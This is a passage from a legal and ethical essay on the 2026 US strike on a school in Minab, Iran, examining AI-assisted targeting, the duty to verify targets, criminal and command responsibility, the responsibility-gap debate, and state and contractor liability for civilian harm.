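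Woodcock and Dorsey fear that rapid targeting will gradually lead lawyers to regard as feasible only what staff can manage at that speed. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology should have the opposite effect, because a force that can check more targets has a duty to do so. Both may be correct, since Woodcock and Dorsey are making a prediction about how militaries will behave, while Shoker and Dorsey are making a claim about what the law requires.

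### Whether the Minab strike was lawful

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can violate the rule of distinction. Boothby thinks the attack appears to have breached Articles 51(2) and 52(1), because the school was a civilian object and the people in it were civilians. Just Security also treats the obligation as objective, meaning that the target must actually be military, but adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. Rona, who used to work in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, doubts that the attack breached the rule if the planners sincerely believed the school was part of the base.

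On Boothby's reading, an attacker who made every feasible check and was still wrong would have broken the law. Such a finding establishes that the victims were wronged but shows little about how careful the planners were. On Rona's reading, the planners' care has to be judged under the duty to take precautions.

Commentators agree more about precautions. Rona concludes that the attack "almost certainly" violated the duty to take them, since a visual inspection would have shown that the building was a school. Just Security calls the failure to keep the data current an independent violation, because the site was fixed and unclassified satellite images showed the change. Human Rights Watch (2026) reached the same conclusion from the use of outdated intelligence, as did Amnesty International in *USA/Iran* after its own investigation.

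Just Security also reads the US targeting manual as requiring current data and a review of all sources, so officers can't simply accept an inherited label. This reading is consistent with reports that the doctrine makes formal vetting optional, because a commander can skip a particular procedure and still have a legal duty to make the check some other way.

A former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst's account makes the failure look less like an isolated lapse. In a Sky documentary described by Woodcock and Dorsey, he says the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He says that they fell far behind, that analysts routinely warned their superiors, and that leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If he is right, the agency knew its records were unreliable. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that relying on data known to be outdated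 is closer to reckless disregard than to an accident. But knowing that the database was generally out of date is different from knowing that this entry was wrong, and the public evidence doesn't establish which commanders knew either of these things.

Lawfire, a blog hosted at Duke University, makes the fullest case that the mistake might have been reasonable. The building had reportedly been the base's command headquarters, and its wall could have looked like protection for an important military site. Some pupils were children of Revolutionary Guard personnel, so anyone watching might have seen men in uniform come and go. Lawfire also calls for investigators to check whether militia trainers used the school, though it offers no evidence that they did.

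These points would matter if someone had studied the site shortly before the attack and misread what they saw, but nobody has reported that this happened. Lawfire's explanation also accounts for the wall but not the playground, the murals or the school's website, and a reviewer who saw men in uniform would presumably have seen children too.

Lawfire also points out that the Manual treats entire military bases as lawful targets. Even if the school had counted as part of the base, the pupils would have remained civilians, and their expected deaths would have weighed against the attack. Boothby thinks Iran clearly breached its own duty by placing a school so close to a military compound. But under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's breach doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

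The duty to cancel depends on facts that are still disputed. A surviving teacher said the first two missiles struck less than a minute apart, which would have left almost no time to reconsider. Just Security describes a longer interval, in which the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents. Boothby wants the inquiry to establish whether the weapon carried a camera and whether an operator could have diverted it. If no one could redirect the missiles in flight, the last chance to cancel came before launch.

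In September a UN fact-finding mission went further than most of these lawyers. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) reports that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target and classified it as indiscriminate. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, which raises questions of criminal intent separate from the duty to verify. It noted that Washington had not answered its requests for information. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The "indiscriminate" label fits Minab awkwardly, since the missiles were apparently aimed at a specific building that the planners took to be military.

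The argument continued in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the available evidence on whether the attack violated the law. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after civilians die. The Minab strike supports that view, because its legality depends on what the planners knew and checked, and the Pentagon has not released that evidence.

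The public record best supports a finding that the attacker breached the duty to take precautions. The site didn't move, the change was visible for years, and the attacker had weeks to prepare. The finding would be weaker if the unpublished inquiry showed that someone had carefully examined a recent picture and made an understandable mistake. It doesn't depend on AI having played any role, because the planners had the same duty to look whether a person or a program proposed the building as a target.

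### Legal review of decision-support software

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the duty probably binds even states outside the treaty. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. It is less clear whether either obligation extends to software that drafts target files.

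The case against reviewing such software as a weapon is that it injures nobody. Armies don't send maps, radios or spreadsheets for weapons review, although people use all of them to plan attacks. A reviewer also needs something to test, and a program that summarises reports can support either a lawful or an unlawful attack, unlike a poisoned bullet, which is unlawful whoever fires it.

"Means or method" is broader than "weapon", and a system that finds and ranks targets changes how an army fights. It would also be odd to exclude such a system from legal review when the missile it helped aim needs one.

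Assaad and Dorsey want reviews to cover decision-support systems, but concede that Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed one. The problems in Gaza came less from the tools' design than from how the military used them. Assaad and Dorsey also say three kinds of technology are hard to review: civilian software that armies adapt, models that change after deployment, and tools that users put to new purposes, as happened with Maven.

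A one-off review of "Maven" would therefore be of little use. Reviewers might approve a tool that summarises shipping reports, and a unit could then connect it to a target database and replace the underlying model. A useful review would cover a particular task with a particular model and data source, and would set conditions, such as a minimum time per target or a duty to resolve warnings. If any of these changed, another review would be needed. Because users can build their own applications, this would be a lot of work for the military's lawyers, so armies would have to reserve it for tools that affect decisions to attack.

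Reviewing the software matters more than deciding whether it counts as a "weapon". A state that skips the review must still verify its targets, but its commanders will find it harder to show that they had grounds for trusting the software.

### Whether AI makes strikes more lawful

Supporters argue that AI helps armies obey the law by bringing together more evidence about civilians than any staff could read. An officer who would once have had only the target file could also see school registers, recent pictures and hospital locations. The Protocol doesn't require armies to use such tools, but a tool that finds a clinic in a warehouse would help a commander do what the law already requires.

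The Pentagon's main evidence is the 97 per cent cut in the time needed to validate information about civilians. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the figure comes from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which developed the AI assistant (AskSage) and a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment. The report also records that the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

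If a check used to take an hour, a 97 per cent cut would reduce it to under two minutes. Checking 1,000 targets would take 30 hours of work instead of 1,000, so nine people could finish in an afternoon. Civilians would benefit greatly, provided the quick check caught as many mistakes as the slow one. A failure to check would also be harder to excuse, because a commander could hardly call a two-minute check impracticable. It isn't publicly known whether Central Command had the tools in February.

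Supporters also cite precision. The Lieber Institute replies that a strike is technically precise if it hits its intended target, whoever is there. The Minab strike was precise in this sense. Accurate missiles reduce the harm from missing, but they don't correct a wrong label in the database.

The civilian death toll depends on the number of strikes as well as the accuracy of each. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Lawfire's introduction to Boothby's post calls the toll in Iran a "remarkable testament" to American and Israeli care, citing about 1,400 reported deaths and more than 15,000 targets by late March. Critics point to the total. Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days.

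Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. Many targets were military sites with few civilians nearby, which lowers the average whatever software the planners used. Israel was also bombing Iran, so the count doesn't measure the results of Maven. Nobody knows how many people would have died in a campaign planned without AI, which would probably have been smaller and slower.

In Somalia, harm to civilians can be compared before and after Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The system had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi, writing for Airwars in November 2026, found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased after AI arrived.

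An increase after December 2017 could have had causes other than Maven. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised civilian deaths without any new software. The official who oversaw Maven's integration described the country as "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts, so results there may not carry over. The system was also an early form of computer vision, so the case is limited as evidence about language models. Still, if Maven had made civilians much safer, one might expect some sign of it.

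A better test would compare strikes made with and without AI in the same campaign, under the same rules and against the same kinds of target. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified.

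## Who can be held personally responsible

A strike can break the law of armed conflict without anyone having committed a crime. A state breaks the law if its forces fail to take feasible precautions, but a court can punish a person only for something the law makes a crime, and only if prosecutors prove the state of mind the crime requires. Rona gives the example of a camp commandant who confiscates a prisoner of war's guitar. This violates the Third Geneva Convention, which entitles prisoners of war to musical instruments, but it isn't a war crime.

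### Why a mistaken strike is seldom a war crime

The planners of the Minab strike probably breached the duty to verify, but the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not make that breach a crime. Rona, who helped draft the elements of the court's crimes, says the treaty's drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions because they thought the standards too vague to justify criminal punishment. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later tied precautions to the rule against attacking civilians, but Rona thinks it far from clear that failing to take them is a crime in itself.

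Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, including schools and hospitals, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and they know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge.

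In the invented harbour case, the commander meant to hit the warehouse but didn't intend to attack a civilian object, because he believed a militia was using the building and had never heard of the clinic on the ground floor. Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so a careless commander who honestly believed the file has the same defence as a careful one, though judges may doubt his honesty if the contrary evidence was on his desk. Just Security applies this reasoning to Minab and concludes that an error based on stale data falls well short of the crime, provided nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

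Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), agrees that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but says gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She argues that the failures at Minab were so apparent that planners could hardly deny that they either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The claim about intent goes too far. People who don't look at a recent picture are usually in a hurry or trust the old one, and neither suggests that they wanted to hit a school. It is more plausible that the planners consciously accepted the risk, but whether that is enough for a conviction depends on the court.

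### Whether recklessness is enough

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a grave breach, a crime that states must prosecute, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A reckless attacker knowingly takes an unjustified risk, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

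Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites support for treating recklessness as wilful. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in its judgment on Stanislav Galić that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill them. W.J. Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, said "wilful" covers "a high degree of recklessness", which would exclude minor risks.

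The ICC has taken a narrower view of its statute. In 2009 its judges held in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, that Article 30 does not cover recklessness. Its appeals judges later required virtual certainty that the result would follow. According to Kumar, the US military also reads "willfully" narrowly, to mean a deliberate act. A commander who suspected that the warehouse contained a clinic and fired anyway might therefore be guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading but not under the other two.

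The best evidence of recklessness at Minab is the report that senior commanders ignored warnings about old data. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), said the target was based on "obviously old info". If the report is right, the commanders knew that labels might be wrong, but not necessarily that this one was, since most old records of naval buildings are presumably still accurate.

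Personal responsibility is harder to judge in a large campaign, because the commander can be practically certain that the target list contains mistakes even though each label is probably right. Suppose each of 1,000 targets independently has a 2 per cent chance of being mislabelled. The odds that any one label is right are 49 to 1, but the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 600 million. If knowing the overall odds were enough for guilt, nobody could lawfully command a large air campaign. A better test is whether the commander had a good reason to leave the risk as high as it was. If the targets couldn't move and a ten-minute check would have removed half the errors, the commander would struggle to justify skipping it.

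More than 100 US-based international lawyers wrote in an April letter that the Minab strike probably broke the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. A reply in Just Security argues that a mistake is a violation only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, and that deciding this takes more inquiry than the letter relied on. Amnesty International (2026) also says the strike would have to be investigated as a war crime if those responsible were reckless. All three positions depend on evidence of what particular officers knew before the ships launched the missiles.

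### Offences in US military law

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American soldiers, lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge ordinary offences. Kumar quotes two former military lawyers who point out that the same murder charge applies to a soldier who kills a spouse in Los Angeles and one who kills a prisoner in Iraq. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, says that murder and manslaughter are poorly suited to targeting decisions.

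Just Security proposes dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, as the more realistic charge. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through negligence. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge applies only to people subject to the Code, which excludes most civilian officials and software engineers.

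The offence also depends on what the rules required. If doctrine makes a vetting step optional, skipping it isn't in itself neglect, and prosecutors have to rely on a more general duty to verify. A military that loosens its procedures before a war can therefore leave itself fewer charges to bring against its own officers afterwards.

The table applies these standards to the commander in the warehouse case.

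| What the commander thought | ICC | Protocol I, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | US dereliction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knew the militia had left and a clinic had opened | War crime | War crime | Yes, though murder would be the obvious charge |
| He thought it quite likely that a clinic had opened, and didn't check | Probably no crime | War crime if the risk was high and unjustified | Yes, if he had a duty to check |
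| He never considered the possibility, but a careful officer would have | No crime | Probably no crime | Yes, through negligence |
| He made every feasible check and was still wrong | No crime | No crime | No |

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they neither ordered nor took part in if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates and that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise that control properly.

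Just Security describes the test for a superior's liability as knowing of the violation or consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated it. The Rome Statute applies that test only to civilian superiors. A military commander can be liable if he should have known of the violation, so a general is more exposed than the article suggests. A defence secretary would normally come under the civilian test, unless judges decided that he had effectively acted as a military commander.

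Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so it offers little basis for prosecution when everyone made the same mistake. If the analyst, the lawyer and the missile crew all honestly believed that the warehouse was a depot, none of them committed a war crime, and the commander has no crime to answer for under Article 28. A language model can't count as the guilty subordinate, because software can't commit a crime. Prosecutors could still charge the commander for his own decision to attack, but they would have to prove his intent or recklessness.

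Rona thinks that those who set the policies behind the Minab strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. He suggests that prosecutors could use defence secretary Pete Hegseth's remarks about "stupid" rules of engagement against him if they could show that such remarks led to rule changes that caused the strike. They would also have to identify a crime, and a policy that makes honest mistakes more common doesn't necessarily lead to a crime. A sailor who launches a missile on orders is liable only if he knew the order was unlawful or if it was manifestly unlawful, and an order to fire at coordinates labelled as a naval base meets neither condition.

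### Which courts could hear a case

The ICC can try crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its nationals. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so the court currently has no jurisdiction over Minab. Iran could accept its jurisdiction through a special declaration, but that would expose Iranian officials to prosecution too. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

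The International Criminal Court (ICC) could in principle hear a case about any war crimes committed during the January raid in Venezuela, because Venezuela was then a member. Afghanistan has been a member since 2003, so the court also has jurisdiction over the American strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. But in 2021 the ICC's prosecutor said that his Afghan investigation would focus on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and the court has tried no American for either strike.

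Courts in other countries could also act. Many states allow prosecution of certain war crimes wherever they happened and whatever the suspect's nationality, so Rona warns that Americans implicated in the school attack may risk prosecution when they travel. But a foreign prosecutor would need evidence classified by the Pentagon.

Lawyers disagree about what the US War Crimes Act covers. Just Security stresses that it covers acts such as murder and intentionally causing serious injury, and excludes collateral damage from a lawful attack. Rona points out that the Act also incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. He argues that this makes inadequate precautions a crime under American law. The rule doesn't mention schools, and a defence lawyer would say that courts shouldn't extend a criminal statute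 to include them. Rona expects no prosecution under the present administration, but he thinks a later one could bring a case because the Act sets no time limit on prosecution when the victims died.

### Six people and one clinic

In the sample audit trail's strike, the search missed the clinic's registration, the analyst deleted the model's "probably", and the lawyer accepted "none known" as an answer about civilians. The table also lists the people who maintained the database and those who bought or built the software.

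| Person | What they knew | What they controlled | Possible charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, a sergeant | The last observation was seven years old, because she closed the warning | The wording of the summary, and whether to open the sources | Dereliction, if her orders required her to resolve warnings |
| Database owner, a civilian | Many entries were overdue for review, but nothing about this one | Which entries to review first, but not how many staff to hire | Probably none, though her agency could dismiss her |
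| Legal adviser, a captain | The edited summary and the reply to his question | His advice, and whether to ask for the evidence behind it | Dereliction, if the rules required him to look beyond the summary |
| Commander, a general | The edited summary, and that analysts had 45 seconds per file | The approval, the pace and the date of the attack | Dereliction, or a war crime if he knowingly took a high and unjustified risk |
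| Buyer, a colonel | The supplier had tested the model on general questions, not on target files | The contract, and whether to test before use | Dereliction, if a rule required such tests |
| Engineer, a contractor | The search missed one scanned record in ten, as he had told the buyer | The search software and its documentation | None for the strike |

The analyst is the easiest to charge, because her duty was specific and the log recorded her clicks. She isn't the most to blame morally, since the general had decided how long she could spend on each file. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that commanders who rely on intelligence services still have a duty to assess how reliable the information is. The general knew the conditions made the information unreliable, even though he didn't know about the clinic.

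Small changes in the facts could change who is to blame. If the analyst had told the general that the data was old and the building might have changed hands, she would have done her job, and he would have been much closer to recklessness. If the engineer had hidden the missing records from the buyer, he might be charged with fraud. He would still be very unlikely to face a war-crimes charge, because liability for helping with someone else's crime generally requires at least knowing about it.

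Investigators are most likely to overlook the colonel, because he made his decision months before the strike and never saw the target. A test on 100 old target files might have revealed the missing records before anyone relied on the search. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover the search software, so he may have broken no rule by skipping such a test.

### The responsibility-gap argument

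Philosophers had asked whether anyone can fairly take the blame for a machine's decisions long before language models reached a headquarters. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict or control what those machines do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, the arguments run roughly as follows:

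1. A person is morally responsible for a death only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control over what caused it.
2. If an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, its programmers can't foresee the choice and the commander doesn't control it.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the deaths it causes.
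5. It is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody responsible for the deaths.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Advice from a language model doesn't fit the premise about control. The general in the warehouse case could have refused the target, asked for a photograph or waited a day. If he approved whatever appeared on his screen, either he chose to give up his control or a superior took it away by demanding 1,000 targets by morning. In both cases, a person with authority decided how much thought each target would get.

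The part of the argument about foresight is stronger. The general couldn't know that the summary had left out a clinic. Commanders have always depended on summaries, but when a human analyst leaves out a clinic, an investigator can ask whether she was careless and blame her if she was. When a model does the analyst's job and leaves out the clinic, no person made that particular omission, and the model can't be held responsible for it.

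That is a real loss, but someone is still responsible for the death. Somebody decided to let the model write summaries, and either knew how often it omitted things or failed to find out. Officers who use a tool with a known error rate accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and they are responsible for whether that risk was justified. They don't need to have foreseen the particular error, just as an officer who sends trucks down an icy road is responsible for a crash without having known which truck would skid.

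Sparrow could reply that this makes people responsible for taking a risk, not for killing the patients, and he is right that the two differ. If the military tested the model, found it better than its analysts and checked its output carefully, some deaths may still follow for which nobody deserves blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that responsibility for each death matters less. People already make blameless mistakes in war, and Sparrow would need to explain why such a mistake is worse when software contributed to it.

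Another reply is that these cases involve too many responsible people, each with a small share. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In the warehouse case, six people each did something questionable, but none did enough for an obvious war-crimes charge. An official's account of the failures behind Minab, carried by KEYT, fits this pattern. Large organisations had such failures before they had AI. A language model adds more people to the chain, such as the buyer and the engineer, and makes it harder to establish what each person contributed.

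Weak enforcement may matter more than the question of who deserves blame. Rona observes that private companies face regulators, courts and customers when their products kill people, while the military is largely insulated from such pressure. He also argues that people who can't easily be held accountable for an AI system's mistakes have less incentive to prevent them. If he is right, settling who deserves blame would change little, because the institutions that could punish those responsible for a strike belong to the government that ordered it.

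### Blame on the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, that the wrong person will be blamed. She compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, she argues, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who often had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

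One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it switched off when doing so was especially hard. Elish objects to accounts that blame only the pilots.

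The case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits the same pattern. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault because she had not been watching the road. Elish's point is only that operators carry blame that others should share, so it can hold even when the operator is at fault.

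An analyst reviewing model summaries is in a similar position. Her employer can call her the human safeguard, give her too little time to be one, and then blame her for approving a summary when something goes wrong. The phrase "human error" encourages this. Officials told The New York Times that Minab probably resulted from human error and not from new technology. The phrase could equally mean an analyst who kept an old label or a leader who cut the staff that looked for civilians, but most readers will think of the analyst.

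### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, according to The Standard's *America's slaughter of Iran's innocents must have consequences*. The crew were looking for a different building that Taliban fighters had taken over. When the aircraft's sensors pointed them to an empty field, they picked out the hospital because it resembled the description. Their headquarters had the hospital's coordinates on a no-strike list but did not notice that the target's coordinates matched.

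The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling to removal from command, and nobody faced a criminal trial. Investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. According to Kumar, the military still said the strike was not a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

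In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched an aid worker's Toyota for hours and mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing. An Air Force inspector general found errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. That December, defence secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to punish anyone.

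The Kunduz strike led to more discipline than the Kabul strike, probably more because of the kind of mistake involved than because it killed more people. In Kunduz, investigators could identify specific rules that specific people had broken. In Kabul, a group of people had convinced themselves of a wrong interpretation, and no single act stood out as a breach. Errors that pass through a model's summary will often look more like Kabul, with several people accepting a plausible account that nobody had properly checked.

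Neither case fits Elish's argument neatly. After Kunduz, the military disciplined a general as well as the people most directly involved in the strike, and after Kabul it punished nobody. The Pentagon was quick to admit the Kabul mistake, so admitting a mistake does not always lead to punishment.

Kumar writes that US inquiries into other strikes, from the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, examined the rules of engagement without investigating possible war crimes, and that the Pentagon disciplined people in only a few cases. She cites the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who argue that so-called mistakes often come from failures the military could have identified and predicted. When an inquiry treats a strike as an isolated accident, later commanders can more easily say they had no warning.

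### Individual liability for Minab

No one is publicly known to have been disciplined or criminally charged over Minab. The Pentagon chose an administrative inquiry, which can establish facts and recommend further steps but can't convict anyone. Kumar doubts that the investigators will even consider war crimes. More than 120 Democrats in Congress have asked the Pentagon whether it will investigate the strike as a war crime.

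As quoted by Opinio Juris, the UN fact-finding mission named only "the United States" in its war-crime finding. A criminal court would need a named person and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The debate has since turned to accountability. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) addresses this subject and considers what the law of armed conflict implies for the United States.

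On the public evidence, the commanders who reportedly put targets on the list despite warnings that the data was old bear the most responsibility. They had the authority to delay and weeks to order new pictures. If CNN's sources are right, dereliction of duty is a plausible charge. A war-crimes charge would need evidence that they recognised a serious risk of hitting civilians, such as a message saying that some of the old sites had probably changed use. No such evidence has become public.

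The analyst who noted the change at the site in 2019 seems the least blameworthy person in the chain. Those who failed to act on the note are harder to judge, because they may never have seen it. Military law generally gives prosecutors only five years to bring a charge such as dereliction, so it may already be too late to charge anyone for a review that went wrong in 2019 or 2020. Prosecutors have until early 2031 to bring such a charge against the officers who approved the February target list.

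## What states and companies answer for

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when none of their members has committed a crime. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributed to it breaches one of its international obligations. Its soldiers' conduct is attributed to it even if they exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove a guilty mind unless the rule that was breached requires one.

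These rules suit a strike that results from many small failures. In the invented harbour case, a prosecutor would have to choose one of six people and prove what that person knew, but a tribunal hearing a claim against the state could consider the conduct of all six together. The state couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the language model, because the state's own officers chose to use it.

A state that breaches international law owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. In the closest precedent to the Minab school strike, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near the Ayder school in Mekelle, Ethiopia, in June 1998, killing dozens of civilians. In 2004, a claims commission that the two countries had set up after their war held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, but did not find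 that it had meant to bomb the school.

That commission could rule only because both states had agreed to it, and no such tribunal exists for Minab. A treaty with the United States once let Iran take some disputes to the International Court of Justice, but Washington announced its withdrawal in 2018. American courts also offer little recourse. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles destroyed in 1998, holding that judges could not review the decision to attack it.

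A settlement between governments is more likely than a judgment. On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that includes a reconstruction and development plan for Iran worth at least $300 billion. Naaman (2026), in *Reparations by Another Name*, argues that this commitment engages the law of reparations, whatever the memorandum calls it. Even if he is right, money for national reconstruction might not reach the families in Minab.

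### Whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state

The Commission's rules list six circumstances that can excuse a state, including self-defence and necessity. Mistake isn't one of them, so a state can plead mistake only if the rule it allegedly broke allows for it. Boothby and Rona's disagreement about the rule of distinction therefore affects who gets compensation. If the rule forbids attacks on anything that is in fact civilian, the state owes reparation however careful its planners were. If a sincere and reasonable belief satisfies the rule, a state whose planners made a careful mistake hasn't breached it and owes the victims no reparation.

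The treaty's wording partly supports the second reading. It forbids making civilians "the object of attack", which describes an aim, and the separate duty to verify targets would add little if every wrong target were already a breach. The argument for the first reading is that the state holds nearly all the evidence about how careful it was, so a family that has to show the strike was not a reasonable mistake needs files that the state can keep secret.

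The United States has described its payments to victims of its attacks as ex gratia, meaning that it made them without admitting any obligation, so its practice doesn't settle whether states must pay. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians who died when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. In 1999 it paid $4.5 million for the people killed and injured when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and it later agreed to pay $28 million for the building.

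This dispute may matter less for Minab than for later strikes, because a careless mistake breaches the duty to take precautions under either reading. But if a commander relies on a well-tested model, makes every feasible check and still hits a clinic, the patients' families would have a claim under Boothby's reading but not Rona's. Better models would make such cases a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

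### Investigations and voluntary payments

States must investigate possible war crimes by their own forces. It is less settled whether they must investigate a strike that looks like an honest mistake, though a state can hardly tell whether a mistake was honest without investigating. A group of UN experts, quoted in Lawfare, a law and security publication, called for an urgent, independent and effective investigation of Minab. The American inquiry is less clearly independent because its findings went to Central Command, whose work it had examined.

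The main US law on foreign claims excludes combat, so civilians whom American forces harm in combat depend on voluntary payments. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020. After the earlier attack on the Kunduz hospital, it paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 a person, compensation for the 157 people Airwars identified by name would total $942,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. At the average paid for the Iranian airliner, about $249,000 a person, it would total $39 million. No rule determines whether the Pentagon must pay or which rate it should use.

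### War torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed making such payments compulsory. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon could cause grave violations nobody intended, and that the state using it should pay. Her article *War Torts* (2022) goes further, proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war. A tort is a wrong for which one person can claim money from another. Many legal systems already require people who use explosives to pay for damage to a neighbour's house, however careful they were.

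Under such a scheme, a family from Minab would have to show only that an American missile killed their child, not what the planners knew, who skipped a check or whether Claude had summarised the file. The scheme would also put the cost on the party best able to prevent the next error. If a $5 million test of a search tool would prevent one strike like Minab, an army would have a financial reason to run the test if it expected to pay $39 million for the strike, but not if it expected to pay $942,000.

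States might not agree to the scheme, since those that bomb most have the least to gain. Some critics would also object that a list of set payments could let states do prohibited things for a fee. Crootof would keep liability for war crimes and ordinary state responsibility alongside the payments. That answers the legal part of the objection, but officials might still start to treat deaths as a budget item. An army that hides among civilians could also increase what its enemy owes, although a tribunal could make both sides pay a share.

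A more troubling objection is that a state could pay to avoid explaining what happened. If payment doesn't depend on fault, the state has no need to release its records, and the families may receive money without learning why the school was on the list. Such a scheme would need a separate duty to publish findings.

### Suing the company that built the software

The Vincennes case also shows why victims seldom succeed in suing a supplier. Some of the passengers' families sued the United States and the companies that had built parts of the ship's Aegis combat system. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both the government and the companies. It reasoned that during combat, nobody owes a duty of reasonable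 care to the people the military targets, even when the military has misidentified them.

Courts have since disagreed about how closely a contractor must work under military command to get this protection. The protection has limits, and in 2024 a Virginia jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three men whom guards had abused in Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. But that case concerned deliberate mistreatment of prisoners and took 16 years to reach a verdict.

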